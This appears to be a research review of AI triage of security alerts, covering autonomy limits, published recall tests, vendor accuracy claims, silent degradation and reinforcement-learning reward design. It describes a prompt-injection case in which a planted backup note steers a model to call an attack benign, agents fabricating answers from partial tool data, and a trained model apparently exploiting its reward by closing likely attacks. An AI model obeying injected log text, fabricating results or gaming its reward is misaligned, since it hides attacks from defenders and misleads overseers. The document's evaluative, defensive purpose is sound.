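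Slankamenac, writing in IT-Online, gives the most practical argument for limits. An agent may gather evidence or isolate one laptop with little or no approval, because the impact is small and someone can undo it. Its authority should shrink as actions become harder to reverse, affect more of the organisation, or change who has access to what. The limit has to be set in the agent's permissions. If a team only writes "don't disable a privileged account without approval" in the prompt, the agent will probably comply, but it can still disable the account.

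The joint guidance gives similar advice about agents in general. It says organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency gains, as quoted by the website AutoKaam.

Closing an alert is hard to place on such a scale because it is easy to reverse in principle but often irreversible in practice. It seems like the mildest action available, since it changes nothing on the network and an analyst can reopen the ticket with a click. Slankamenac himself mentions closing "obvious false positives" among the useful things AI already does. But somebody has to discover a mistake before reversing it. The owner of a wrongly isolated laptop will complain within the hour, whereas when an agent wrongly closes an alert, only the attacker knows, so no one reports the mistake.

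An error rate that is tolerable for other actions can also be too high for closing alerts. Slankamenac suggests that leaders might accept one or two percent of an agent's immediate actions being wrong, with staff reversing those by hand. That is reasonable for isolating laptops. But if the same limit applied to closures, even the tool in the example that closed all 10,000 alerts would meet it, because only 0.1% of its closures were wrong.

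A team can avoid this by judging the alert instead of the action, for example with Chowdhury and Tanvir's cost-based threshold. Suppose a missed attack on an ordinary laptop does 10 times as much harm as a false alarm, and one on the server that controls everyone's logins does 1,000 times as much. An alert should then go to an analyst if its chance of being an attack is above about 9.1% on the laptop or 0.1% on the server. An alert with a 1% chance could close automatically on the laptop but should go to an analyst on the server. A fixed rule that sends every alert about login servers to a person is a cruder form of the same calculation, but it doesn't need a trustworthy probability from the model.

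Attackers often start on unimportant machines. A laptop may matter little until an intruder uses it to reach the login server. The harm from missing an alert therefore depends on what the attacker would do next, which nobody knows at triage. Classifying machines by value may leave the model to decide the early alerts that look minor, which are the ones that give a team the most time to respond.

### Where the arguments conflict

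Letting the model recommend and having a person decide is an obvious response to prompt injection, but it protects only as long as analysts keep checking independently. Suppose the attacker with the false backup note gets the model to draft "scheduled backup, benign". If the analyst signs the draft after only reading it, the attack succeeds and the review has added just one click. Checking the backup schedule would stop the attack by showing that no such job exists, but the analyst would then repeat much of the work that the model was supposed to save. Bainbridge expected people to stop making such checks, though how often they do has to be measured by experiment.

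Repetition and persuasion don't weaken fixed rules, but someone has to write them well. A rule that reserves alerts about login servers for human review can rely on the organisation's own register of machines, which an outsider cannot change by typing into a log. A rule that lets the model close alerts when its confidence exceeds 0.9 is also fixed, but the model produces the confidence score, and a good cover story may raise it. The advice to allow automatic closure when confidence is high has this problem unless the team checks the evidence some other way.

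Rules also cannot fully replace the model's judgement. Firewalls and predefined response scripts have acted automatically for years. In Slankamenac's view, generative AI adds the ability to read context and choose between actions. If a team could write down in advance which alerts are harmless, it would hardly need a language model. A team can forbid the model from closing certain alerts, but it still depends on the model's judgement for the rest. Tests can show how much such rules limit the harm from the model's mistakes.

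Setting the model's authority by the consequences of each decision can make the human-factors problem worse. If the model handles the easy alerts and analysts receive only the serious ones, the analysts lose routine practice. Bainbridge warned that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. Reserving more alerts for people would preserve their skills, but Slankamenac points out that requiring approval at every step brings back the delay that automation was meant to remove.

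All three arguments are weakest for alerts that nobody was going to read, which is where the case for AI is strongest. An attacker gains little by getting a model to close such an alert, and analysts lose no practice because they weren't doing that work. Closing it still carries some risk, since someone might return to an open alert, while a closed one is marked harmless. The arguments get stronger as the tool takes over alerts that people were reading. How much of that work a team should hand over depends on six questions, which the two sides answer differently.

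| Disputed question | Case for letting AI close alerts | Case for limiting it |
|---|---|---|
| How often does AI dismiss real attacks? | Rarely. Prophet claims accuracy above 98%, and the alternative is often that nobody looks. | Possibly often. One model in Canale's simulations lost 17 of the 39 attack cases that reached it. |
| Does its quality decay unnoticed? | Teams can track results for each kind of alert, and analysts will have more time to tune the AI's rules. | Networks and attackers change, and wrong closures can end up as training data, as *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* warns. |
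| Can attackers steer it? | The risk is manageable with narrow permissions and monitoring, as for any privileged software. | Yes, and David C doubts that a complete fix will ever exist. |
| Do analysts catch its errors? | They should, because less routine work leaves more time for judgement. | Less and less, if attention and practice fade as Bainbridge predicted. |
| Do fixed rules contain its errors? | Largely. An agent cannot use a permission it doesn't have. | Only in part. Permission to close alerts is itself the risk, and someone has to know which closures are safe. |
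| Can a team measure what it misses? | Yes, from the recorded reasoning and the tool's agreement with analysts. | Not from those alone. Most of the agreement concerns harmless alerts, and a wrong closure raises no alarm. |

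## How often AI triage dismisses real attacks

Published tests differ widely in how often AI triage dismisses real attacks, even when no attacker tries to fool the model. In one, models that could search the logs dismissed a real attack in 7 of 400 runs. In another, an AI agent closed 70% of the alerts that belonged to an attack. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the model could look up, how it treated a search that found nothing, and how hard the attack was to recognise.

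### A simulated company with known attacks

We can't tell exactly how many attacks a real company's triage dismissed, because nobody knows every attack in its logs. Canale avoids this problem by generating the logs with a simulator. His simulated company has 200 people, 343 devices, and 23 services running on 166 machines. Its 35 log sources record about 415,000 events a day, and the simulator labels every event that belongs to an attack.

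The 26 attack types come from five scenarios:

- an intruder works through an employee's compromised laptop
- someone runs an unreviewed program on the company's servers
- an insider misuses emergency access
- someone copies out user data or the weights of an AI model
- an attacker abuses a legitimate service.

The simulator also produces harmless activity that resembles these attacks, such as nightly backups and engineers dealing with an outage. This activity caused about half of the false alarms that reached triage.

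The triage test covers two simulated days in which the company launches a service, reorganises its teams and has a holiday, so some legitimate behaviour is unusual. The detection software spends the first 12 hours learning what is normal, and Canale scores the remaining day and a half. In that time the software raised 114 alerts and caught 39 of 73 attack cases.

### What the models closed

Canale gave those alerts to two Google models. In the basic set-up, each model received a fixed bundle of evidence, and in the agent set-up, it could look up recent events for any person or device.

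| Triage | False alarms a day | Detected attack cases lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 (31%) |
| Gemini 4 agent | 9.3 | 9 of 39 (23%) |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite agent | 18.7 | about 5 of 39 (13%) |

The set-ups that dismissed fewer real attacks also left more false alarms open. The smaller model with tools dismissed the fewest attacks, so the tools may have made the models less likely to close alerts without making them much better at telling attacks from harmless activity.

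Analysts can also cut false alarms without a language model by reading only the alerts to which the detection software gives the highest risk scores. In other simulated runs with the same kinds of upheaval, this caught 44% of all attacks with at most ten false alarms a day. With the Gemini 4 agent, 41% of attacks reached analysts, along with 9.3 false alarms a day. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different runs, and the 44% is a best case because Canale set the cut-off knowing which alerts were real. Even so, the language model may have added little for a team that can handle ten false alarms a day.

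A SOC's usual statistics would have hidden the real alerts that flash-lite wrongly closed. Canale's figures imply that the model closed 81 of the 114 alerts. False alarms fell by 92%, and the share of remaining alerts that were real rose from 57% to 88%. However, 36 of the 81 closed alerts contained part of an attack. In five of those 36, the attack's events weren't among the 25 events that the model was shown.

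More wrongly closed alerts didn't mean more lost cases either. Gemini 4 closed 21 alerts that showed an attack, and 12 cases were lost. In a variant where a fixed rule sent rare, severe signals straight to analysts, it closed 22 alerts that showed an attack, but only 9 cases were lost.

Every event the models cited was in the material they had received, and on real attacks more than half of the cited events belonged to the attack. The models often looked at the right events and still judged them harmless. When Canale removed background details about people's roles, working hours and devices, flash-lite's recall across all 73 attacks fell from 30% to 21%, and false alarms did not decrease.

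A repeat run gave the same verdict on every alert, so asking again wouldn't have exposed the mistakes. The models' stated confidence wasn't a good guide either. Canale measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. Flash-lite scored 0.25, the same as a model that always claimed 50% confidence, and Gemini 4 scored 0.18.

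### What the simulation leaves out

In this single-author preprint, Canale tests an architecture he had proposed in an essay. He has published his code, and several of his results count against the design, which makes them more credible.

The comparison in the table comes from a single two-day run. If the 39 cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the loss rate would be about 29% to 59% for flash-lite and about 19% to 46% for Gemini 4. A difference of five cases doesn't establish that Gemini 4 is the better triage model, though it may well be. Canale ran Gemini 4 at a low reasoning setting, so it might do better at a higher one.

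Attacks are unrealistically common in the simulated company, at about 49 a day for 200 people. More than half of the scored alerts were real, compared with about 0.01% at the Illinois supercomputing centre. In practice, a much smaller share of the remaining alerts would therefore be real. The effect on the loss rate is harder to predict. The model processes each alert separately, so rarity alone doesn't change that rate. But a real company produces a wider variety of unusual but harmless activity, and a model that treats attacks as rare may close more alerts.

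The triage results all come from simulated logs, and the logging is also unrealistically good. Every system records what it should, and the identity tables that link people to devices are complete. Canale therefore calls his positive results best cases. When he ran the detection methods on 58 days of real authentication logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, they detected the activity of a red team (testers acting as attackers) only once within his alert budget.

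The loss rate also depends on which detector produces the alerts. In one simulated run, 37% of all attacks reached analysts when Gemini 4 triaged alerts from the detector used in the table. With a detector that spreads evidence across linked accounts and devices, 67% reached them, at the same 3.3 false alarms a day. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model's loss rate in one SOC will hold in another.

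### Triage from a summary and triage with a search

In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov tested how much a model gains from being able to search the logs. They took two half-hour stretches of logs from one web server in a public dataset. In one stretch an attacker probed the server, guessed passwords and tried to get in, while the other contained no attack. They invented an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour" and asked four small or inexpensive models for a verdict, 100 times per model on each stretch.

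In the simple version, a model received the alert and an overview of the network logs, with the number of events and the most frequent alert types and addresses. No model called the attack malicious. The paper's text says that they all classified it as benign, but its results table lists 264 of the 400 answers as "uncertain" and 136 as "benign". Google's Gemma 3 gave 100 of the "benign" answers, and it also called the quiet stretch benign every time.

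An analyst can review an alert marked "uncertain", so only the "benign" answers would have caused a silent failure. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* concludes that a capable model given unstructured context "will guess", but GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" every time.

In the structured version, the model first planned a search. It could choose up to four prepared database queries and write one of its own, and it had to run a keyword search through the text logs. A separate call to the same model summarised the results, and another either gave the verdict or requested one more round.

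| Model, with structured search | Attack called malicious | Attack called benign | Quiet period called benign | Quiet period called uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 3% | 85% | 14% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 0% | 89% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 4% | 52% | 48% |

On average, the models recognised the attack in about 93% of runs and dismissed it in under 2%. GPT-5-mini never missed it, but it would have sent every false alarm to a person, so it would have saved no reading time. Claude 3 Haiku, released in early 2024, had the best balance because it never dismissed the attack and cleared most of the harmless runs.

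The 100 runs repeat one investigation, so they measure how consistent a model is on this attack and provide little evidence about other attacks. This attack was also easy to find, because the logs contained 286 failed logins for a single account from a single address, and the model had instructions to look for repeated login failures, with "failure" as a suggested search word. The study shows that a model can miss an obvious attack if it sees only a summary, but its 93% figure is not an estimate of how often AI recognises attacks in general.

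### When a search finds nothing

Tsegai and colleagues ran a larger test with ALERT-BENCH, their benchmark of 1,247 alerts. It replays four days of recorded logs through a working SIEM. The logs come from a later version of the dataset that the Oslo group used. The agent starts with one alert, decides what to search for, and must either escalate or dismiss the alert. The main error measure is the share of attack alerts that the agent dismissed.

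The paper tested five common agent designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest made up to three searches and then gave an answer. Of the others, one searched step by step, one took a majority vote over three investigations, and two reviewed their own conclusions in different ways. The simplest design did best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, while the worst dismissed 70.2%.

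Empty searches explain part of this. The step-by-step agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. Treating it as a sign that the alert is harmless is usually correct, because most alerts are harmless. Across the five set-ups, investigations that found no records led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 wrong ones.

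Self-review made decisions worse. One method fixed 25 wrong decisions but turned 132 correct ones into errors, mostly by reversing decisions to escalate. Four of the five set-ups also retrieved fewer useful results before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though nobody is expected to check a dismissal.

Tsegai and colleagues then built their own system, AIDA, to address these weaknesses. One agent investigates and commits to a conclusion. A second agent challenges that conclusion without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a judge makes the decision. AIDA dismisses an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity is harmless or the investigation is sufficiently complete. With the same model, it dismissed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, at about 11 cents per alert.

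Most of AIDA's improvement in recall probably came from how its investigating agent searched and what its instructions said about empty results, rather than from the debate between agents. On a subset with 54 attack alerts, the investigating agent caught 50 by itself, and the full system also caught 50. The extra agents mainly reduced false alarms, from five to one. This is encouraging because instructions are easy to change.

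AIDA's results also depend on the model. With Qwen3.5 9B it again caught 50 of the 54, but with Llama 3.1 8B it caught only 5. GPT-OSS 120B, which is more than ten times the size of either, caught 33. A team that switches models has to test again, even if everything else stays the same.

If analysts had been reading 72% of the real alerts, none of the five ordinary set-ups would match that rate by taking over the whole queue, but AIDA would. Its 96.9% would be enough even if analysts had been reading 95%.

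That result may not carry over to more serious attacks. AIDA missed only 3 of the 220 alerts about directory listing and website scans. Of the other five alerts, it missed all three about scans for network services and one of the two about an intruder gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate an error rate, but a SOC would care far more about an intruder gaining administrator rights than about a directory scan.

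The authors also adjusted AIDA's instructions using other alerts from the same four days. They then tested it, without further changes, on a different recorded attack that included password cracking and data theft, and it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. This is a good result, but the sample is small and comes from the same family of datasets.

These rates can't be compared directly with Canale's. The main test has one attack campaign with 225 alerts, and even the worst set-up escalated 67 of them. No set-up missed the campaign by Canale's method of counting.

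### Benchmarks that test other skills

Several better-known benchmarks don't measure how often a model wrongly closes alerts. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) contains multiple-choice questions about malware reports and published descriptions of attackers. According to *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), a model earns the exact-match point only if it selects all the correct options and no others. The questions test knowledge and careful reading, which an analyst needs, but the model never decides whether to close an alert, so a high score doesn't show how likely it is to dismiss a real attack.

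Tsegai and colleagues describe two benchmarks that come closer. ExCyTIn-Bench has agents query security logs to answer questions about an attack. An agent can tell from the question what to look for, which it often can't from an alert alone. SIABench has agents triage alerts, but it supplies a selected recording of the network traffic with each one. Its agents therefore don't have to decide what else in the organisation's logs to examine, which is where many of the ALERT-BENCH agents went wrong.

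Model age also limits these results. GPT-4.1 was about eighteen months old when Tsegai and colleagues published, and the Oslo group chose small models partly for their price. Newer models may dismiss fewer attacks, but Gemini 4 is recent and still lost 12 of 39 cases in Canale's simulation, so upgrading may not solve the problem.

### What a vendor's 98% measures

When the security company CrowdStrike (2025) launched its triage agent in February, it reported "a more than 98% agreement rate" with its own analysts' decisions. By December, CrowdStrike (2025) was advertising "over 98% decision accuracy" and defined accuracy in a footnote as matching those analysts. The product's datasheet lists the figure as "+98% accuracy".

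This measure counts the agent as accurate when it makes the same mistake as the analysts. CrowdStrike trained the agent on millions of its analysts' triage decisions, so it may well share their blind spots. The measure can also understate the agent's accuracy, since the agent may have been right in some cases where they disagreed.

The denominator matters even more. Let A be a tool's accuracy over all alerts and π the share of those alerts that are real. The tool gets a share 1 − A of the alerts wrong. In the worst case every error is a dismissed attack, so

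share of real alerts dismissed ≤ (1 − A) / π.

With 98% accuracy, the tool dismisses at most about 7% of real alerts if 30% of alerts are real, and at most 20% if 10% are. If 2% or fewer are real, it could dismiss every one of them. CrowdStrike's posts give neither the share of real attacks in the test nor a separate score for them, so the 98% figure doesn't show whether the tool dismisses few real attacks or many.

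The simplest ALERT-BENCH set-up was about 93% accurate, yet it dismissed 40.4% of real attacks. With 18% of the alerts real, it could have dismissed at most 41% at that accuracy. It came close to that limit because 91 of its 92 errors were missed attacks.

Overall agreement can also hide disagreement about attacks. All five ALERT-BENCH set-ups gave the same verdict on at least 86% of the harmless alerts, but on only 26% of the attack alerts.

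CrowdStrike suggests that reliable AI triage lets customers make their detection rules more sensitive, because the agent will handle the extra noise. This might catch attacks that less sensitive rules miss. But most of the added alerts would be harmless, which lowers π, so we could infer even less from the same 98% about how many attacks the agent dismisses.

*100 Wrong Verdicts a Day*, from competitor D3 Security, makes the related criticism that a tool with 99% accuracy makes 100 mistakes on 10,000 alerts. The article calls dismissed attacks "the half" of the mistakes that should worry people, but they can't literally be half when attacks are rare. If only 10 of the 10,000 alerts are real, at most 10 of the 100 mistakes can be dismissed attacks. Neither the accuracy nor the number of mistakes shows how many attacks the tool dismissed, so a buyer needs to know how many real attacks were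 in the test and how many of them the tool closed.

Prophet's 98% claim at least covers real attacks. It would be useful evidence if Prophet published how many attacks there were, how it knew they were real, and how many alerts its tool escalated.

### People and AI on the same alerts

No published study seems to have tested analysts and an AI on the same alerts and checked both against known answers. This is a serious gap because the case for AI triage depends on a comparison with people.

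Moosmann and colleagues measured 79% recall for analysts working without AI. This falls between the 60% of the simplest ALERT-BENCH set-up and AIDA's 97%, but the comparison means little because the two attacks in the analysts' test had little in common with the website scans that the agents mostly judged.

Canale compares automatic responses with those of a simulated human reviewer. When the system acted on the model's verdicts, it contained 17 attacks, half of them within about 9 minutes. When the simulated reviewer checked every alert, it contained 32, half of them within about 29 minutes. This illustrates how a team might miss more attacks in exchange for faster containment, but it doesn't show how well real analysts would have judged those alerts.

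Ndichu and colleagues list a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff, and class it as vendor or preprint evidence. A trial of an assistant measures how people work with AI, so it wouldn't show how many attacks the AI would dismiss by itself.

CrowdStrike probably comes closest to having the missing comparison, since its analysts and its agent have judged the same alerts. To test both, someone would have to establish independently which of those alerts were real attacks, checking even the alerts that both closed.

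## How triage gets worse without an error message

A published loss rate describes a tool on the day somebody tested it. After that, logs go missing, the company and its attackers change, the tool learns from its own decisions, and the supplier replaces the model. Any of these can make triage dismiss more attacks without producing an error. SOC dashboards mostly track open alerts, false alarms and minutes per ticket, which can stay level or improve while recall falls.

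### Missing logs and empty searches

At 23:00 UTC on 2 September 2024, some of the programs that collect logs inside Microsoft's cloud began failing to upload them, and some of that data can't be recovered. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs* traces the failure to a bug that surfaced when Microsoft rolled out a fix for a different logging problem. Microsoft noticed on 5 September but took two more weeks to introduce a workaround. It kept restarting the programs or their servers, which only partly worked. Business Insider quoted a customer notice that covered 2 to 19 September, while Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* and SC Media's *Microsoft customer security logs misplaced due to vulnerability* report that the losses ended in early October.

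The gaps affected sign-in records from Entra, Microsoft's login service, and alerts in Sentinel, its SIEM. Customers' applications kept running, so they had no outage to report. Cybersecurity Dive quotes a Microsoft vice-president saying the company had contacted every affected customer, but also cites the researcher Kevin Beaumont, who knew of two customers that had lost data and had not been notified. None of these reports mentions a successful attack, but an attack during the gaps would have left less evidence.

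A customer's dashboard might have shown slightly fewer alerts. An alarm for dead feeds might not have gone off, because some logs were still arriving. To notice a partial loss, a team has to compare the number of events from each source with the number that source normally sends at that hour.

An earlier failure in Azure's China regions was much easier to notice. An internal audit had recorded the wrong owner for two critical domains, and Microsoft flagged them as candidates for shutdown. On 23 April 2024, Sentinel searches failed and some alerts may never have fired. Microsoft says databases, backups and messaging also had problems that morning, so customers had other signs that something was wrong.

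An empty search result looks the same whether nothing happened or the relevant logs never arrived. A failed search returns an error, which Tsegai and colleagues record separately from empty results in their benchmark. A SOC can do the same and send any alert with a failed search to an analyst.

The agents tended to dismiss attacks after an empty search, and more so after several. The step-by-step agent escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty searches. For harmless alerts, empty searches changed the closure rate by at most 2.8 percentage points in any of the five set-ups.

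This difference would help hide a dead feed. In the earlier example, 10 of the 10,000 alerts are real. If a feed failure left every search by that agent empty, then at its measured rates it would close practically all of the real alerts instead of 3, while total closures would change by less than 3%. Few managers would investigate such a small change. The rates are only associations, though, because nobody cut a feed in the benchmark, and the alerts with empty searches may have been harder to begin with.

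An AI agent may be more likely to make up an answer when it gets incomplete data than when it gets none. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested language-model agents with broken tools. In 6% to 26% of the runs with a fault, the agent confidently made up an answer. The figure reached 38% when the tool returned partial data, but when the tool denied access outright, the agent mostly reported that it had no answer. Agents that made up answers had accepted the bad data the first time they received it, before any retry. The paper covers tool use in general, so its rates may not apply to triage, but incomplete logs like Microsoft's in September 2024 would be partial data of this kind.

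Some tools truncate data as part of their normal operation. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then describes as "the records". Canale's pipeline cuts the detailed content of each event to 400 characters before the triage model receives it. The incriminating part of a long command line could therefore be missing from the model's input even though the log is complete.

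Testing results against facts that must hold can catch such faults. If a server logs a heartbeat every minute, a search for an hour of heartbeats should return 60. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) gave the outcomes of such checks to a judge model, which flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault and 13.9% of the clean ones. At the latter rate, a SOC with 10,000 alerts and healthy logs would get about 1,390 unnecessary warnings. Most agents also ignored the evidence unless their instructions allowed them to decline to answer. Having the code around the model withhold a result that failed an exact check was more reliable.

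The triage report also has to state what the agent couldn't check. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, accepts an answer that reports the failed tool and labels what the agent couldn't verify. It fails an agent that switches to other tools and presents the result as complete. An analyst can use "no suspicious logins found" only if the report also states whether the login records were available.

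Reference tables can also go missing. Removing the background details that come from these tables cut flash-lite's recall from 30% to 21%, but false alarms stayed the same, so nothing on a dashboard would have changed. When Canale withheld only the device inventory from the detection stage, recall barely moved but false alarms rose from 31 to 51 a day, because the software treated a person's laptop and account as unrelated and raised alerts on both. Analysts would probably complain about that within days. Because a missing table doesn't always increase false alarms, a team has to check directly that the model received it.

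Total log volume is also a poor guide to whether detection still works. In Canale's simulation, removing performance monitoring data, 14% of all events, made no measurable difference to detection, but removing the records of running programs and network connections cut one detection method's recall from 72% to 28%. A team should set its strictest volume checks on the sources that most of its detections depend on.

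### New attacks and new normal behaviour

Complete logs don't help much when the rules were written for other attacks. Canale finalized his detection rules using 16 attack types and then wrote ten new types. Tuned rules caught 85% of the attacks of the original types and 22% of the new ones. Tuned graph fusion, which spreads evidence across linked accounts and devices, fell from 97% to 30%. The complete pipeline, with Gemini 4 at the end, caught 113 of 128 attacks of the original types (88%) and 14 of 81 of the new ones (17%).

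These figures compare two groups of attacks in the same simulations, so they don't show a system getting worse over time. His recommended detectors were also poorly suited to six of the ten new attack types. Three were unusually large data transfers visible in a single log, for which he had no suitable measure of normal volume. Another three, including logins from two distant cities within minutes, were caught almost only by a separate method that the recommended pipeline leaves out. Part of the fall was therefore due to missing detectors rather than excessive tuning. When he added measures of normal volume for each hour of the day, the pipeline caught 29 of the 39 large transfers.

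A SOC's alert counts would show neither problem, and drills with familiar attacks would keep giving good results. Only attack types that nobody used for tuning would expose the loss.

Harmless changes can hide attacks too. One of Canale's signals is a program that runs for the first time anywhere in the company. His fusion method discounts rules that fire often. In the version he recommends, a signal of strength s from a rule that fires f times a day gets the weight

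w = s / (1 + f/10).

A rule that fires once a day keeps about 91% of its strength, while one that fires 300 times a day keeps about 3%. When staff installed 300 new harmless programs a day, fusion caught 5% of attacks that used new malicious programs, down from 70%. False alarms rose only from 38.0 to 38.5 a day, so the dashboard would look normal. Counting how often each rule fires would show that the rule for new programs had stopped carrying information.

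A classifier that examined the program files themselves brought recall back to 93%. But such classifiers also drift, as Canale found with real Windows programs collected between 2019 and 2020. He trained one on three months of files and tested it on the next eleven. Its AUC, the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one, never fell below 0.9986. But although he had set the alarm threshold to flag 100 of every 100,000 harmless files, the classifier flagged 350 per 100,000 in one month and 620 in another.

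AUC can stay high while triage gets worse because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every file's score rises by the same amount, the order stays the same but more harmless files cross a fixed threshold. A dashboard would still show a nearly perfect AUC, but tracking the alert rate at the threshold would reveal the change.

Unlike the extra false alarms, missed malware goes unnoticed. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of monthly samples. The classifier caught 70% to 96% of it, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from known families.

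Monthly retraining had mixed results. In February 2020, the retrained classifier flagged 0.03% of harmless files, compared with 0.62% for the one that wasn't retrained, but it missed 4.1% of malware, compared with 1.4%. A team that judged them only by false alarms would have chosen the classifier that missed almost three times as much malware. By July, the retrained classifier caught more malware, 99.5% compared with 96.2%.

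These tests concern rules and conventional classifiers, which supply the alerts that a language model triages. The model's instructions can also go out of date. Canale's prompt describes nightly backups and emergency access during incidents as common and legitimate. If a company stopped its nightly backups, the prompt would still list them as an innocent explanation until somebody edited it. For alert filters, Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing on data from after the training period and reporting how performance changes over time, since a random split of old and new alerts would hide those changes.

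### Learning from its own closures

Security teams have good reason to add exceptions to noisy rules. In Canale's simulated company, one set of detection rules raised about 4,310 false alarms a day. The software then learned which accounts and devices set the rules off harmlessly and suppressed those combinations, which cut false alarms to 62 a day but lowered recall from 69% to 60%. Most SOCs would accept that loss in recall, because nobody could have read that many false alarms.

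Triage can get worse when a team bases an exception on a wrong closure. Suppose an intruder runs a remote administration tool on a server every night for a week and does nothing else. The triage model closes the alerts as routine maintenance, and the team adds an exception for that tool on that server. When the intruder later uses the tool to copy data, the rule raises no alert. The dashboard would count the exception as a successful fix for a noisy rule. To find such mistakes, a team can give each exception an expiry date and periodically let the suppressed rule send alerts to a separate queue.

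A tool that consults its past verdicts can repeat a mistake even when its rules haven't changed. It might find seven similar alerts that were closed as benign and treat them as seven pieces of evidence, although six of those closures were based on the first. Counting only closures that somebody checked independently would avoid this.

Wrong closures also end up in the labels used for retraining and testing, as in the commercial SOC's incident records. If nobody discovered the selective tool's three mistakes in the 10,000-alert example, the records would contain only the seven attacks it escalated, and its measured recall would be 100%. Ndichu and colleagues describe using analysts' feedback to adjust later filtering and detection, so a later attack of the same kind might not even raise an alert.

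### When the reward favours closing

Training can push a model towards closing alerts even when every label is correct. Canale first trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model that anyone can download, on labelled alerts. He then applied GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers the same alert eight times and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The simulator's labels determined the reward for each verdict.

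| Verdict | Reward if the alert is harmless | Reward if it is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (close) | +1 | −1 |
| Needs review | 0 | +0.5 |
| Malicious | −0.5 | +1 |

Let p be the probability that the alert is an attack. Leaving aside smaller rewards for citing the right events, the average reward for closing it is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p,

and the average reward for sending it to review is

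(1 − p) × 0 + p × 0.5 = 0.5p.

If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing it has a higher expected reward than asking for a review when 1 − 2p > 0.5p, which gives p < 0.4. A model that maximised this reward would therefore close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. Answering "malicious" has an expected reward of 1.5p − 0.5, which exceeds that of a review above p = 0.5, so asking for a review is the best answer only between 40% and 50%. The threshold based on harm, with a miss counted as ten times as bad as a false alarm, was about 9%.

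To test the result on unfamiliar attacks, Canale kept ten attack types out of training. Four of them reached triage, in a total of 83 alerts. The table shows what the model closed after one or two passes through the labelled data, and after each of six reinforcement learning runs that started from the one-pass model.

| Training | Familiar attack alerts closed | Held-out attack alerts closed | False alarms closed |
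|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data, one pass | 10.6% | 36.1% | 89.3% |
| Labelled data, two passes | 2.4% | 13.3% | 88.7% |
| GRPO, run 1 | 33.5% | 85.5% | 98.7% |
| GRPO, run 2 | 14.1% | 56.6% | 95.0% |
| GRPO, run 3 | 17.1% | 67.5% | 94.3% |
| GRPO with a penalty for moving far from the starting model | 17.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% |
| Run 2 with five times the penalty for closing an attack | 13.5% | 43.4% | 96.2% |
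| Run 3 with five times the penalty for closing an attack | 17.6% | 69.9% | 96.2% |

All six training runs made the model close more of the 83 held-out attack alerts, up from 30 to between 36 and 71. They also made it close more false alarms, so a dashboard would have shown training as a success. The second pass through the labelled data made the model close fewer attack alerts and hardly changed how many false alarms it closed, so further training doesn't have to make a model worse. The figures for held-out attacks depend heavily on one type, emergency access without an incident, which accounts for 56 of the 83 alerts.

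Canale hypothesizes that the model learned to exploit the reward, and that its performance fell most on unfamiliar attacks because it gave them the lowest probabilities. He can't read those probabilities from the model because it stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, a pattern it had learned from the labelled examples.

His test of the explanation gave mixed results. With a penalty of L for closing an attack, closing an alert is the better choice when the probability p that it is an attack is below 1 / (1.5 + L), so raising L from 1 to 5 should have lowered the threshold from 40% to about 15%. Wrongful closures of held-out types fell from 56.6% to 43.4% in one run but rose slightly in the other.

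The larger penalty may have had little effect because GRPO scores each answer relative to the other seven. If seven answers ask for review and one closes a real attack, the closure gets a score of −2.47 whether the penalty is 1 or 5, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards in the group. The penalty's size matters only when a group contains at least three different rewards. Also, only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups in each run had any differences in reward to learn from.

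Reinforcement learning does not always increase wrongful closures. When Canale included all attack types in training, one run reduced them from 27% to 16%. He thinks GRPO may move a model towards a particular closure rate, whether the model starts above or below it, but the runs don't establish that. They do give teams good reason to test each newly trained model on attack types it hasn't seen, regardless of how its false alarms have changed.

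In a working SOC, the labels would also be less reliable than the simulator's. Suppose analysts had wrongly closed 30% of real attacks, spread evenly, and the team used those closures as labels. An alert with probability p of being an attack would then have only a 0.7p chance of being labeled an attack. With the original reward, a model would earn more by closing any alert for which 0.7p < 0.4, or p is below about 57%. This would include some alerts that were more likely than not to be attacks.

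### A changed model

Replacing the model can also change a team's verdicts. Canale ran five models at the end of the same pipeline, on three simulated two-day periods. The outcome of 25 detected attacks depended on the model's verdict.

| Model at the end of the pipeline | False alarms a day | Attacks lost, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 11.1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B, labelled data, one pass | 2.2 | 15 |
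| Qwen3-4B, labelled data and GRPO | 7.5 | 4 |
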